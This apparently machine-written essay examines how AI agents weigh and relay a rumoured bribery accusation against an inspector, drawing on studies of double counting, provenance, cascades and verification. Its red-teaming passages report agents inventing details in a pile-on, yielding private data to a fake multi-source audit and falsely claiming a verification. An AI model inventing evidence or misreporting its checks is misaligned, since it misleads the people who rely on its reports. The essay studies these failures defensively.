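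Repetition adds evidence if agents are selective about what they repeat, as David Coady thinks people who repeat rumours are. If each agent passes on 30% of the true accusations it hears and 20% of the false ones, each retelling multiplies the odds that an accusation is true by 1.5, and three retellings raise its probability from 14% to about 35%. But the retellings add this much only if the agents have different reasons for rejecting stories. If all three reject the same implausible stories, the second and third retellings add little evidence.

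### Copies often don't look like copies

The wording of the four messages may not reveal whether they are copies. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two reports, and the same argument applies to four. (A "Sybil" is a security term for one party using many identities.) Four copies and four independent reports could have identical wording, yet the right answer is 14% in one case and 81% in the other. A rule that uses only the messages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 33 percentage points in one of them.

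Similar wording is still a clue, at least for text that people reprint. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of wire services, shared owners or syndication. Their detector caught 92% of a set of lightly edited reprints, but none when language models reworded the same articles. AI agents reword messages whenever they summarise them, so their copies will often look like separate reports.

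Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They made up false claims about invented people, showed the claims to four models as reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
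|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 went from mostly rejecting the claims to mostly accepting them, and telling them that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference. The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps too much. Three copies of a story should count as one report, and the model had accepted claims 64% of the time after one report, but with the note it accepted none. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones because they had only the reports to go on, as does an agent that hears about Vale.

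Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. People make the same error, though. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people systematically double-counted information from a common source.

### Counting each source once can go too far

Several reports from one source can be stronger evidence than a single report, though they are weaker than the same number of reports from independent sources. If three agents separately interview the same witness, for example, the second and third interviews guard against mishearing but not against a witness who is lying.

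In a simple model with normally distributed errors, m reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, they are worth m reports, and if ρ is 1, they are worth one. If ρ is 0.5, three interviews are worth 1.5 independent reports, and even a thousand interviews are worth slightly less than two.

Bara measured this correlation by having AI agents read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. Each agent had to work out the revenue by combining figures in the memo. Bara then pooled the answers with a formula that treats them as independent. The formula's 95% range contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one answer, but only 26% of the time with 32 answers drawn from the same memo. The agents all ran on one small model and tended to misread a memo in the same way. Bara estimated that 32 readings of one memo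 were worth only about 1.2 independent reports. The formula worked well when sixteen agents each had their own memo.

Agents' reports can therefore lack independence even if none of the agents has heard from another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. For example, four agents could all read the same news story about Vale and miss the same "allegedly".

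*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether telling a model to count each source once helps. Each puzzle had three reports from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports were copies, counting the source once gave exactly the right answer. When the reports shared a source label but erred independently, the rule discarded good evidence. On the independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and became less accurate, because their answers had been nearly exact without it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, became more accurate with the instruction when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent.

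So strong models can weigh dependent reports well when they know how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues included that information in their prompts, but it is missing from the messages about Vale.

### When an accusation returns to its author

Engineers who work on sensor networks call this problem data incest. Suppose two radar stations are tracking a ship. The first sends its estimate to the second, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the first station treats the reply as a new measurement, it assigns its estimate more confidence, although neither station has observed the ship again.

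*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives the example of a customer who writes a bad review of a restaurant. A second customer also gives a bad rating, partly because of that review. The first customer returns, sees that somebody agrees, and posts another bad rating, so the first customer's opinion has now counted twice.

The same thing could happen with Vale. The supplier's agent has one report that Vale takes bribes, puts the chance that it is true at 14%, and tells the purchasing agent. A week later the purchasing agent mentions that it has heard Vale takes bribes. If the supplier's agent counts this as a second report, it moves to 32%. Two more such exchanges take it to 59% and then 81%, as high as four independent sources would. Neither agent has lied, and both may sincerely report that others have confirmed the charge.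 *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes how this arises among AI agents that broadcast their updated beliefs at different times without tracking which observations those beliefs already include.

One remedy is to keep track of provenance, the record of where a claim began and who passed it on. Suppose two buyers' agents have both heard the supplier's report, and each also has separate evidence of its own that is just as strong. Each is at odds of 9 to 19. An agent that combined their odds as if they shared no evidence would reach 81 to 19, or 81%. If it knows that both include the supplier's report, it can divide out the extra factor of 3 and reach 27 to 19, or 59%.

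Hamdi and Krishnamurthy work out when this correction is possible in general. An agent must have a direct link to everyone whose contribution it needs to subtract, and exact correction is impossible in some networks. They also assume an administrator who can see who told whom. A company might fill that role for its own agents, but nobody does so for agents from different companies.

Models can learn to use provenance when they have it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on sets of reports labelled as new observations or repeats. With ordinary training, eight repeats in a row shifted a model's odds up or down by a factor of roughly three. With training that penalised such shifts, the factor was about 1.1, and the models still responded to new evidence. The labels were always accurate, however, and Huang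 and colleagues treat finding out where a report came from as a separate problem.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that, where possible, machines should send one another only what is new in their measurements, not their overall estimates. An agent could likewise tell others what it has itself found out about Vale, if anything, but not its overall opinion.

When engineers don't know where estimates came from, they combine them conservatively. The best-known method is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two measurements, each with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1. If they are independent, combining them cuts the variance to 1/2. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, because the second measurement may only repeat the first.

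The equivalent for accusations is to stay at 14% no matter how many agents repeat the charge. This protects Vale from copied reports, but it is unfair to real victims. Four people who had each paid Vale a bribe would together be believed no more than one of them alone.

Where the right answer falls between 14% and 81% depends on how readily agents copy accusations. Suppose each source would accuse a corrupt inspector 30% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. Four independent sources would then all accuse an honest Vale in 1 case out of 10,000, and a corrupt Vale in 81. One source and three agents that always repeat what they hear would produce the same four messages in 1,000 cases out of 10,000 if Vale is honest, and in 3,000 if Vale is corrupt. Copying makes four matching accusations so much more likely that even if the purchasing agent was 90% sure beforehand that the sources were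 independent, it should put the chance that Vale is corrupt at only about 16%. If each copier repeats only one accusation in five, that chance is about 70%. An agent that doesn't know where the reports came from therefore needs some idea of how easily accusations spread among the agents it deals with.

### How careful agents can all follow the same mistake

Agents can agree for bad reasons even if each has its own evidence and reasons well. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this happens and called it an informational cascade. Their term describes how decisions come to match, whereas in rumour research a cascade is a chain of sharing.

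Suppose everyone knows that one of two inspectors, Vale or a colleague, took a bribe, and that each is equally likely to be guilty. Buyers decide one after another which inspector to drop. Each has a private clue that points to the guilty inspector two times out of three, and each can see whom earlier buyers dropped but not why.

1. The first buyer's clue points to Vale, so the buyer drops Vale.
2. The second buyer's clue also points to Vale, so this buyer does the same. Had it pointed to the colleague, the two clues would have cancelled out, and we can assume that the second buyer would have followed their own.
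3. The third buyer's clue points to the colleague. But the first two decisions reveal two clues against Vale, which outweigh one, so the third buyer drops Vale too.
4. The fourth buyer realises that the third would have dropped Vale whatever their clue was. The third decision is therefore no evidence, and the fourth buyer is in the same position as the third. So is everyone after them.

A hundred buyers may drop Vale even if the last 98 clues all point to the colleague. Their agreement is only as strong as the first two clues, which put the odds of Vale's guilt at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In one such cascade in five, then, the buyers drop the innocent inspector. If they had shared their clues as well as their decisions, the hundred clues together would almost certainly have identified the guilty inspector.

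Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of AI agents that learn from one another's decisions in this way will always end in a cascade. Letting each agent see the private observations of the last few agents doesn't prevent it. In one example, agents used the model Mixtral to judge whether an internet user was spreading hate speech, and in one of the two runs shown they settled on the wrong answer. The theorem covers only agents in which a language model reads the text and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. An agent that decides by writing out its reasoning could be more or less easily swayed by other agents' decisions.

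Shared lists of people to avoid are especially prone to cascades. If the purchasing agent sees only that thirty buyers have listed Vale, it can't tell what each of them knew about him. If the list also gave each buyer's reason, the agent would see that 28 of them listed Vale because others had.

### A pile-on and a false consensus

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests of some of these problems on a live internal platform, where more than 100 AI agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums and messaged one another. Over weeks of activity, the agents had built up reputations through votes and comments. An agent with a low score could lose access to some of its tools.

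In one test, the researchers got an agent to post an invented warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The posting agent's owner had neither written nor approved the warning. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up supporting details, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

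None of this agreement was evidence, because the original claim was invented. The made-up details were worse for the accused than plain copies would have been, because a reader who sees the same sentence five times may suspect copying, while five different stories look like five witnesses. Votes made the problem worse by pushing objections out of favour.

In another test, one party posed as several independent sources, who all asked for private information for the same made-up audit and vouched for one another. An agent that tried to confirm the story with another source was therefore asking the same party again. Many agents complied, and one reported completing a verification that did not appear in the system logs. Others refused because they did not accept agreement among the sources as proof.

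Microsoft Research gives few figures for this test, so it is hard to say how often the trick would work. Also, the target in the pile-on was another agent, and agents might hesitate more before inventing details about a person. Still, both tests count against accepting claims just because many agents repeat them. Habiba and Khan (2025), in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, suggest that agents should accept only information that passes integrity checks or "is corroborated by multiple peers". But the invented warning had 42 agents commenting on it. Habiba and Khan also suggest that agents pass on information about sources and confidence with a claim. That would have helped more, provided the agents were honest about having no source.

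Two of the agents studied by Shapira and colleagues made a similar mistake while reaching the right conclusion. A researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and that they should stop listening to the impostor. Both agents correctly refused. But to make sure, they asked the Discord account in question, and took its reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof.

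An impostor would have given the same answer, so the reply barely changed the odds that the account had been stolen. The agents then congratulated each other, and one remarked that the other had "caught it too—good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account and ran on the same model, so there was very little redundancy. If the account had been stolen, both would have been wrong.

Doug had seen the problem when the emailer offered other ways to prove who they were, and replied that accepting them would let the emailer decide what counted as proof. But it didn't apply the same reasoning to the Discord account. In the Vale case, the purchasing agent shouldn't ask only the references that the accuser supplies, and it shouldn't treat the accuser's second statement as support for the first.

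### Who saw it, and who told whom?

Professional fact-checkers trace a repeated claim to its origin instead of counting the pages that repeat it, according to research by Wineburg and McGrew (2019) that *LaunderBench* (2026) cites. The purchasing agent can do much the same by asking the four agents a few questions.

It should begin by asking who saw Vale take a bribe. Two agents might name a contractor who says she paid one, while the other two can name nobody. Those other two have given it no reason to think there is a second witness. An agent that names no witness should not be believed more for giving vivid details, as the pile-on shows, unless somebody could check them.

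Next, the purchasing agent should ask who told whom, and when. If the supplier's agent sent its message on Monday and the others first mentioned Vale on Wednesday, they may have heard the accusation from that agent, directly or through others. The purchasing agent should include itself in this history, because one of the four may be repeating what the purchasing agent said last month.

Reports from two people who have never spoken may still have one origin. Suppose Vale, a strict inspector, fails two contractors in the same week. Both are angry, and each accuses Vale of wanting a bribe. Vale's strictness would explain both accusations even if Vale never took bribes. Accusations from two contractors who passed their inspections but say they had to pay would be much better evidence, because those contractors have no such grievance and are admitting that they paid a bribe.

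These questions can't settle everything. Bara points out that a provenance record can show that one report derives from another but can't rule out every hidden common cause, and that people who want to seem independent can falsify it. Honest accusers may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Bara leaves open how sources could prove they are separate without revealing who they are. For now, someone the accusers trust, such as an investigator, can learn their names and confirm to others only that they are two different people with separate accounts.

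If none of the four agents can say where the charge came from, and accusations spread easily among them, the purchasing agent should keep its estimate close to 14%. That is still high enough to justify reporting the charge to an anti-corruption office, which could look for the witnesses, but not high enough to justify warning other buyers.

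## Checking an accusation before passing it on

The purchasing agent can look for its own evidence and revise its 14% estimate before deciding whether to warn anyone about Vale. Some checks take an AI agent almost no effort, but others require access or authority that an agent set up to buy building materials won't have.

### Checking the charge against Vale

The agent should first confirm who sent the message, because an impostor may have invented the charge and put the supplier's name to it. A digital signature can confirm the sender's identity, but not that the charge is true. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between AI agents, points out that the sender is the party whose claims are in doubt, and that a lying agent's message is still false when signed.

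Next, the agent has to work out who "R. Vale" is. If the district employs both a Robert Vale and a Rosa Vale and the agent picks the wrong one, it will pass on a false accusation even if the original was true. The supplier's agent may be able to give a first name, an office or the date of an inspection. A web search for the surname is a poor substitute because the agent could mistake a news story about a different Vale for supporting evidence.

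The agent can then trace the charge to its first source by asking who saw the bribe and who told whom, and find out how that person could know. The source may be a contractor who says she handed Vale an envelope herself, or one who is only guessing that Vale takes bribes because a rival's site passed so quickly. The agent may be able to look up how quickly the site passed. Often the agent can't reach the first source, because the supplier's agent recorded the charge but not where it came from, or because its operator has told it not to name customers.

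An AI agent has an advantage over most people in searching for records. It can read court judgments, disciplinary decisions and hundreds of published inspection reports in minutes, and search its operator's own files for odd payments around the time of Vale's visits. It can't see Vale's bank statements or personnel file and shouldn't try to, but investigators can sometimes demand such records.

It could also ask Vale. A bare denial would change little, since a guilty inspector would deny it too. But Vale may know something the agent can check, such as having been on leave on the day of the alleged payment. Asking is also risky, because a corrupt inspector might destroy documents or punish the contractor who talked. An agent that buys timber also has no authority to confront a public official in its operator's name. It should raise the matter with its operator, who can decide whether to approach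 Vale and how to do so without exposing the contractor.

Careless checking spreads the accusation. If the purchasing agent asks ten other buyers whether Vale takes bribes, all ten will have heard that Vale might. It would do better to ask how inspections in the district usually go, without mentioning Vale or bribery.

Finally, the agent should write down what it has not confirmed. A useful note might read: "Sender confirmed. Vale identified as the northern district's inspector. One contractor reportedly paid in March; nobody has spoken to her. No court or disciplinary record found. Vale not asked." The word "checked" would leave out most of this. It might also be untrue, as when an agent on Microsoft Research's platform reported a verification that did not appear in the logs. *PCM* would send an agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent doesn't control, so that the recipient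 doesn't have to take the agent's word for them. The signature could show that the agent searched the court records, but not that the records were complete.

### What English judges asked of newspapers

The most developed list of what care a serious allegation calls for comes from a libel case, *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1999. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued over a *Sunday Times* article that accused him of deliberately misleading the Irish parliament. The court had to say when a newspaper should have a defence even though it can't prove that its story is true. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, listed ten things to consider:

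1. how serious the allegation is;
2. how far the subject is a matter of public concern;
3. whether the source has direct knowledge, a grudge or a payment to earn;
4. what steps the newspaper took to verify the story;
5. the status of the information, for instance whether a respected investigation has already looked into it;
6. how urgent the matter is;
7. whether the newspaper asked the accused for comment;
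8. whether the article gave the gist of the accused's side;
9. the tone, since an article can raise questions without stating an allegation as fact;
10. the circumstances of publication, including the timing.

Lord Nicholls said that the list was illustrative and that the weight of each factor depends on the facts of the case. The factors also affect one another. A more serious charge does more harm if it is false, so it needs more checking, but it may also describe a danger that can't wait. If Vale has just passed a block of flats with lethal wiring and families move in tomorrow, the purchasing agent should alert the building authority tonight and say that it has checked nothing. If the agent is only choosing an inspector for next month, it has time to look for the contractor. Urgency can excuse passing on a charge unchecked, but not stating it as fact, because the evidence is no stronger.

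A source's motives matter in a similar way. If the supplier has a grudge, the agent needs more confirmation from other sources. Hearing Vale's side also becomes more valuable, because Vale may be the only person who would mention that the supplier failed an inspection last spring.

Lord Nicholls rejected a rule, proposed by Reynolds's lawyers, that a political report always loses its protection if it leaves out the other side. He said a journalist doesn't always have to approach the accused. But the newspaper still lost its case because its reporter left out the answer Reynolds had given in parliament. The reporter hadn't believed it. Lord Nicholls held that a journalist may disbelieve an explanation and say so, but that disbelief was not a good reason to leave it out of a hard-hitting article about a named person. Likewise, an agent that thinks Vale's denial is false should still pass it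 on with the charge.

Section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* replaced the Reynolds defence, including its ten factors, in England and Wales from January 2014. Publishers now have a defence if they show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. According to the official *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*, the older cases remain a helpful guide but don't bind the courts.

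Even under the old law, the Court of Appeal described the factors as pointers and "not a series of hurdles" in *Prince Radu of Hohenzollern v Houston & Anor*. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz and others* (2020), the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges should not use them as a checklist under section 4, and that the old and new defences are not equivalent. So meeting all ten factors isn't enough for a publisher to win. But the list is still as good a guide to being careful as it was in 1999, and most of it applies to private messages as well as newspapers.

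A recent case shows how much checking a serious accusation can involve. In April 2021 the *Guardian* reported that 20 women had accused the actor Noel Clarke of groping, harassment and bullying. He sued, and in *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Ltd* (2025) the High Court dismissed his claim, finding that the articles were substantially true and that the public interest defence applied. To decide whether the editor reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, the judge considered the steps taken to verify the story, the chance Clarke was given to comment, and the tone of the articles.

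Wiggin's *Noel Anthony Clarke v Guardian News & Media Limited* (2025), by the law firm that acted for the newspaper, describes how the newspaper checked the women's accounts before publishing. Reporters looked for corroborating evidence, and two long memoranda set out the case for publishing. The newspaper first gave Clarke about 29 hours to reply, later extended over three weekdays, and his reply led the reporters to do more checking. The judge accepted the short deadline because Clarke had first-hand knowledge of the events and had known about the investigation for weeks. Clarke had also been contacting sources, and the newspaper reasonably feared that he would press them to retract, so their safety was a reason to give him less notice than fairness alone would suggest.

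### What a check is worth

Few agents can do as much as the *Guardian* did, and for most accusations they shouldn't try. Suppose the purchasing agent puts the probability of the charge at p = 0.3, the benefit of relaying a true charge at B = 4 and the harm of relaying a false one at H = 6. Relaying it unchecked is worth

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3.0,

and silence is worth 0, so without a check the agent should say nothing.

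Now suppose it can search the records first, and relay the charge only if the search supports it. The search supports 80% of true charges and, by bad luck or a mix-up of names, 10% of false ones. This policy is worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.96 − 0.42 = 0.54.

The search is therefore worth making if the combined burden of delay and computing is less than 0.54. If the burden is greater, silence is better.

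The agent could also ask a human, who might call the contractor or know that the supplier has a grudge. Suppose the human approves 95% of true accusations and 2% of false ones, but an hour of human time counts as a loss of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the search.

| What the agent does | Value before costs | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the charge unchecked | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |
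| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches the records | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Asks a human | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Searches, then asks a human if the search supports the charge | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The last option does best because only 31% of accusations get past the search, so the human has far fewer to consider. But this assumes the human brings separate evidence. A busy manager who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" will repeat most of the agent's mistakes.

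A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the agent does. With these values of B and H, the agent should relay a charge when it is more than 60% likely to be true. If p starts below about 16%, it stays under 60% even if the search supports the charge, and if p starts above about 87%, it stays over 60% even if the search finds no support. A single report justified a probability of 14%, which a supportive search would raise only to 57%. At these stakes, the agent would need a stronger check, such as hearing from the contractor herself, before warning anyone.

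All these numbers are invented, but it is realistic that the operator pays for the check while Vale suffers most of the harm if nobody checks. An operator that considers only the effects on itself will check too little.

### Reminding people to think about accuracy

People often pass things on without checking them, and some psychologists blame inattention. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues reported that people could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well when asked to judge accuracy, but that a headline's truth had much less effect on whether they would share it. The team then messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two unreliable news sites, asking each to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Afterwards, the news those users shared came from somewhat more reliable sources.

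Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden repeated an experiment by Pennycook's team that used headlines about COVID-19. They found no significant effect with 701 participants, and a small one after adding 882 more. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. Other researchers argued that the prompts had little or no effect on American conservatives.

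Even a 10% reduction could matter if people's behaviour changed as much as their stated intentions. It would lower an R of 0.9 to 0.81, shrinking the average cascade from ten sharers to about five. A claim with an R of 2 would still spread easily, because its R would fall only to 1.8.

Accuracy prompts are less promising for accusations against private people. They remind people to use what they already know, and someone who has never heard of Vale can think hard about whether Vale takes bribes and still not know.

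### Do AI agents check what other agents tell them?

AI agents do check one another's claims when the evidence is easy to inspect. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) put current frontier models into teams of three to repair software, with a shared message board. When one agent posted that a line of code was faulty, the others typically inspected the code themselves before endorsing the diagnosis or acting on it, though Zhang doesn't report how often. Every agent could open the repository containing the code, whereas no file the purchasing agent can open will show whether Vale took an envelope.

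*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, June 2026) tested what happens when agents can rely only on what other agents tell them, using three open-weight models and questions on common sense, moral judgment and general knowledge. A single agent that read a false passage relevant to the question lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy. Irrelevant text of similar length usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so the loss came mainly from the falsehood rather than from distraction.

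In the main experiment, three agents debated each question for up to five turns after one, two or all three of them had read the false passage. No agent was trying to deceive the others. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that answered independently, with the same number misinformed. When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote without debate. On the moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 points, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. Debate helped only when most of the agents were misinformed, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote.

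Becker and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage, and did no measurable harm when the passage was true. The second was a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions for two of the models. They point out that the verifier spoke only after the agents had stated their solutions. An agent that checks an accusation should probably do so before it takes a side.

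These debates had no step for looking anything up, so they show how much agents discount a doubtful claim, not whether they would check one. They also used the passages most likely to mislead. A warning works best when the model knows enough to answer the question without the passage, which is not the case for Vale.

Telling agents to insist on evidence can also make them stubborn without making them more discerning. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged seven models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. When the users cited a source that the models couldn't consult, five models gave way more readily, and four became worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. Basta and colleagues then told the models to change an answer only if re-examining it, or evidence they could check, supported the change. This mostly affected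 how readily the models gave way, and only one model became better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

The records search shows why that matters. If the purchasing agent became so reluctant that it passed on only 40% of true charges and 5% of false ones, its policy would be worth 0.27 instead of 0.54. It would pass on fewer false accusations but also withhold half of the true warnings it used to give.

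A firm rule worked better in a second experiment by Basta and colleagues. The models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. The models faced challenges from users, not reports from other agents, but an operator could try a similar rule that lets an agent name a person in an accusation only after a separate system confirms that the agent has completed certain checks.

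Handing the job to a dedicated fact-checker also has problems. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network that began with 50 AI agents and ran for 40 steps, with false stories making up about a tenth of the posts. One condition had no fact-checking. In the others, a separate language model reviewed posts and removed those it classified as false with high confidence, or the agents wrote and rated corrective notes, or both. Liu and colleagues ran every condition with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

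Without any checking, false posts received only 2% to 3% of all likes, shares and comments, so these agents were more cautious than the people on Twitter. With a separate fact-checker, reactions to false posts rose from 149 to 736 for DeepSeek-V3, from 12 to 374 for GPT-4o and from 38 to 349 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that every kind of fact-checking suppressed misinformation. Reactions to true posts also rose steeply, and the share going to false posts grew for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o but fell slightly for Claude. The agents' own notes worked better than the separate fact-checker with all three models. False posts then drew 125 reactions for DeepSeek-V3, 35 for GPT-4o and none for Claude, although GPT-4o's 35 was still more than the 12 without any checking.

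The agents may have become less careful because they assumed that someone else had checked whatever was still on display. Liu and colleagues mention studies in which people trusted unflagged content more when other items carried warnings. If accusations work the same way, an agent that hears an accusation against Vale on a network with a fact-checker may take the lack of a warning as the fact-checker's approval.

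The fact-checker also made many mistakes. When GPT-4o relied on its memory and reviewed five posts per step, it caught 64% of the false posts, but nearly four in five of the posts it flagged were true. With web search, it caught every false post, but the share of flagged posts that were true stayed about the same. When it reviewed ten posts per step with web search, it caught 90% of the false posts, and about half of its flags were right.

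### Would a duty to check stop agents from working?

An AI agent may handle thousands of messages a day. If it had to trace every claim to a witness, search the records and write to everyone involved, it would have no time for its other tasks, such as making purchases. Even discussing a question with other agents takes a lot of computation. Becker and colleagues' three-agent debates used between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), while three separate answers used fewer than 5,000.

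The duty to check is too narrow for this objection, which would be a good one if agents had to check everything. It covers only claims that could damage an identifiable person, and only when the agent is about to relay them. An agent can nearly always meet it with no extra work by leaving the accusation out. The purchasing agent can do its job of buying materials without telling anyone what it has heard about Vale.

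The objection is stronger for agents whose job is to pass on accusations, such as software that sorts tenants' complaints for a housing authority. They can't leave the accusations out or investigate each one, but often they don't need to investigate because the recipient can. In the earlier example of the anti-corruption office, H was 1, B was 9 and the charge against Vale was 34% likely to be true. If the agent searched the records and found nothing, the probability would still be slightly above the 10% needed to justify telling the office. The agent should therefore report the charge whatever the search would show, so it can skip the search. It should still check that it has the right Vale, since that takes little effort and a mistake would send investigators after somebody else.

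Agents may also not notice when they are relaying an accusation, and this worry is harder to answer. A summary of two hundred messages can include "Vale, bribery concerns" even though the agent never decided to accuse anyone. An operator can have a second program scan outgoing messages for named people and alleged wrongdoing, and hold back the few that contain both. The program will miss some accusations and hold back some harmless messages.

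Agents can also share the work of checking an accusation if they pass it on with a record of what they have checked. If the purchasing agent's record shows that it worked out which Vale the supplier meant and found no court case, the next agent can concentrate on finding the contractor.

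## Hedging, attribution and how they are lost in retelling

A record of what an agent has checked saves the next agent work only if it is passed on with the accusation. Each time an agent summarises a message or saves it to memory, it may keep "Vale takes bribes" and drop the words that showed how little anyone knew.

### Four ways to qualify an accusation

The purchasing agent can qualify the charge against Vale in four ways:

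- It can give its degree of confidence: "Vale may take bribes."
- It can name its source: "The supplier's agent told me."
- It can describe the kind of evidence, such as whether somebody saw a payment, heard about one or inferred it from how quickly a site passed.
- It can give the state of checking: "I found no court record, and nobody has asked Vale."

Most everyday hedges, such as "possibly" and "I think", express only the speaker's confidence. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* notes that linguists have debated how sharply to separate words for certainty from words for the source of information. In practice, a speaker's certainty often doesn't match how direct their evidence is. A contractor who saw Vale pocket an envelope in poor light may be unsure despite having direct evidence, while someone who heard the story third-hand may be certain.

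An agent's stated confidence is not much use to a recipient on its own. If two agents both say they are "fairly sure" about Vale, the recipient can't tell whether they are relying on the same contractor, or how easily either agent becomes sure of things. If they name their sources, the recipient can at least see any overlap.

A named source helps only if somebody can find it. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* describes an experiment in which people passing rumours along a chain tended to credit "a friend of a friend", which kept the rumour believable but left nobody accountable for it. In another study, people in small-scale societies in Ecuador tended to present second-hand information as their own when it benefited them.

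Some hedges are unrelated to the evidence for a claim. In the care-team meetings studied in *Capturing Workplace Gossip as Dynamic Conversational Events*, people who were clearly criticising someone often added phrases such as "I don't want to badmouth". Such phrases may make the speaker seem kinder, but they give the listener no reason to doubt the criticism.

### The message about Vale, written badly and well

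Here is a bad version of the purchasing agent's message:

"There are some concerns that Vale may possibly be involved in bribery."

The message sounds careful because it is full of hedges, but they repeat one another and don't tell the recipient who is concerned, whether anybody saw anything or whether anybody has looked into it. The recipient can do little except avoid Vale or ignore the message. If the supplier's agent later tells it the same story, the recipient may mistake this for a second report.

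A better version, addressed to the anti-corruption office, might read:

"On 3 May a supplier's agent told me that R. Vale, the northern district's inspector, takes bribes. It says that a contractor, whom it has not named, paid Vale in March. I found no court or disciplinary record. Nobody has spoken to the contractor or asked Vale, and I have no evidence of my own. Please do not pass this on outside your office."

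The office can now ask the supplier for the contractor's name, skip the search the agent has already done, and recognise the same story if it hears it from someone else. The message leaves out the agent's estimate of 14% because it already takes the supplier's report into account, and the office might count that report twice.

The better message is also about five times as long, so an agent that summarises it will have plenty to cut.

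### A hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured what such cuts do to a text. They had AI agents pass texts along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share "the important parts of this information" with the next agent. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every text, all with one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash.

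Their first study began with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8, or 34%, survived to the end, by which time the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while the result of the council vote survived in 30% of them. About half of the hedges and reported claims were gone after a single retelling. A final step, in which an agent rewrote the text for a human reader, restored almost nothing.

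Ghafouri and Ferrara call this "certainty inflation", because a tentative claim can reach the end of the chain without its qualification. The first study is weak evidence for that. It tracked only two hedges, and one was in a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". If the whole warning disappears, losing the hedge misleads nobody. Ghafouri and Ferrara say the facts behind the hedges often survived, but they don't give a rate.

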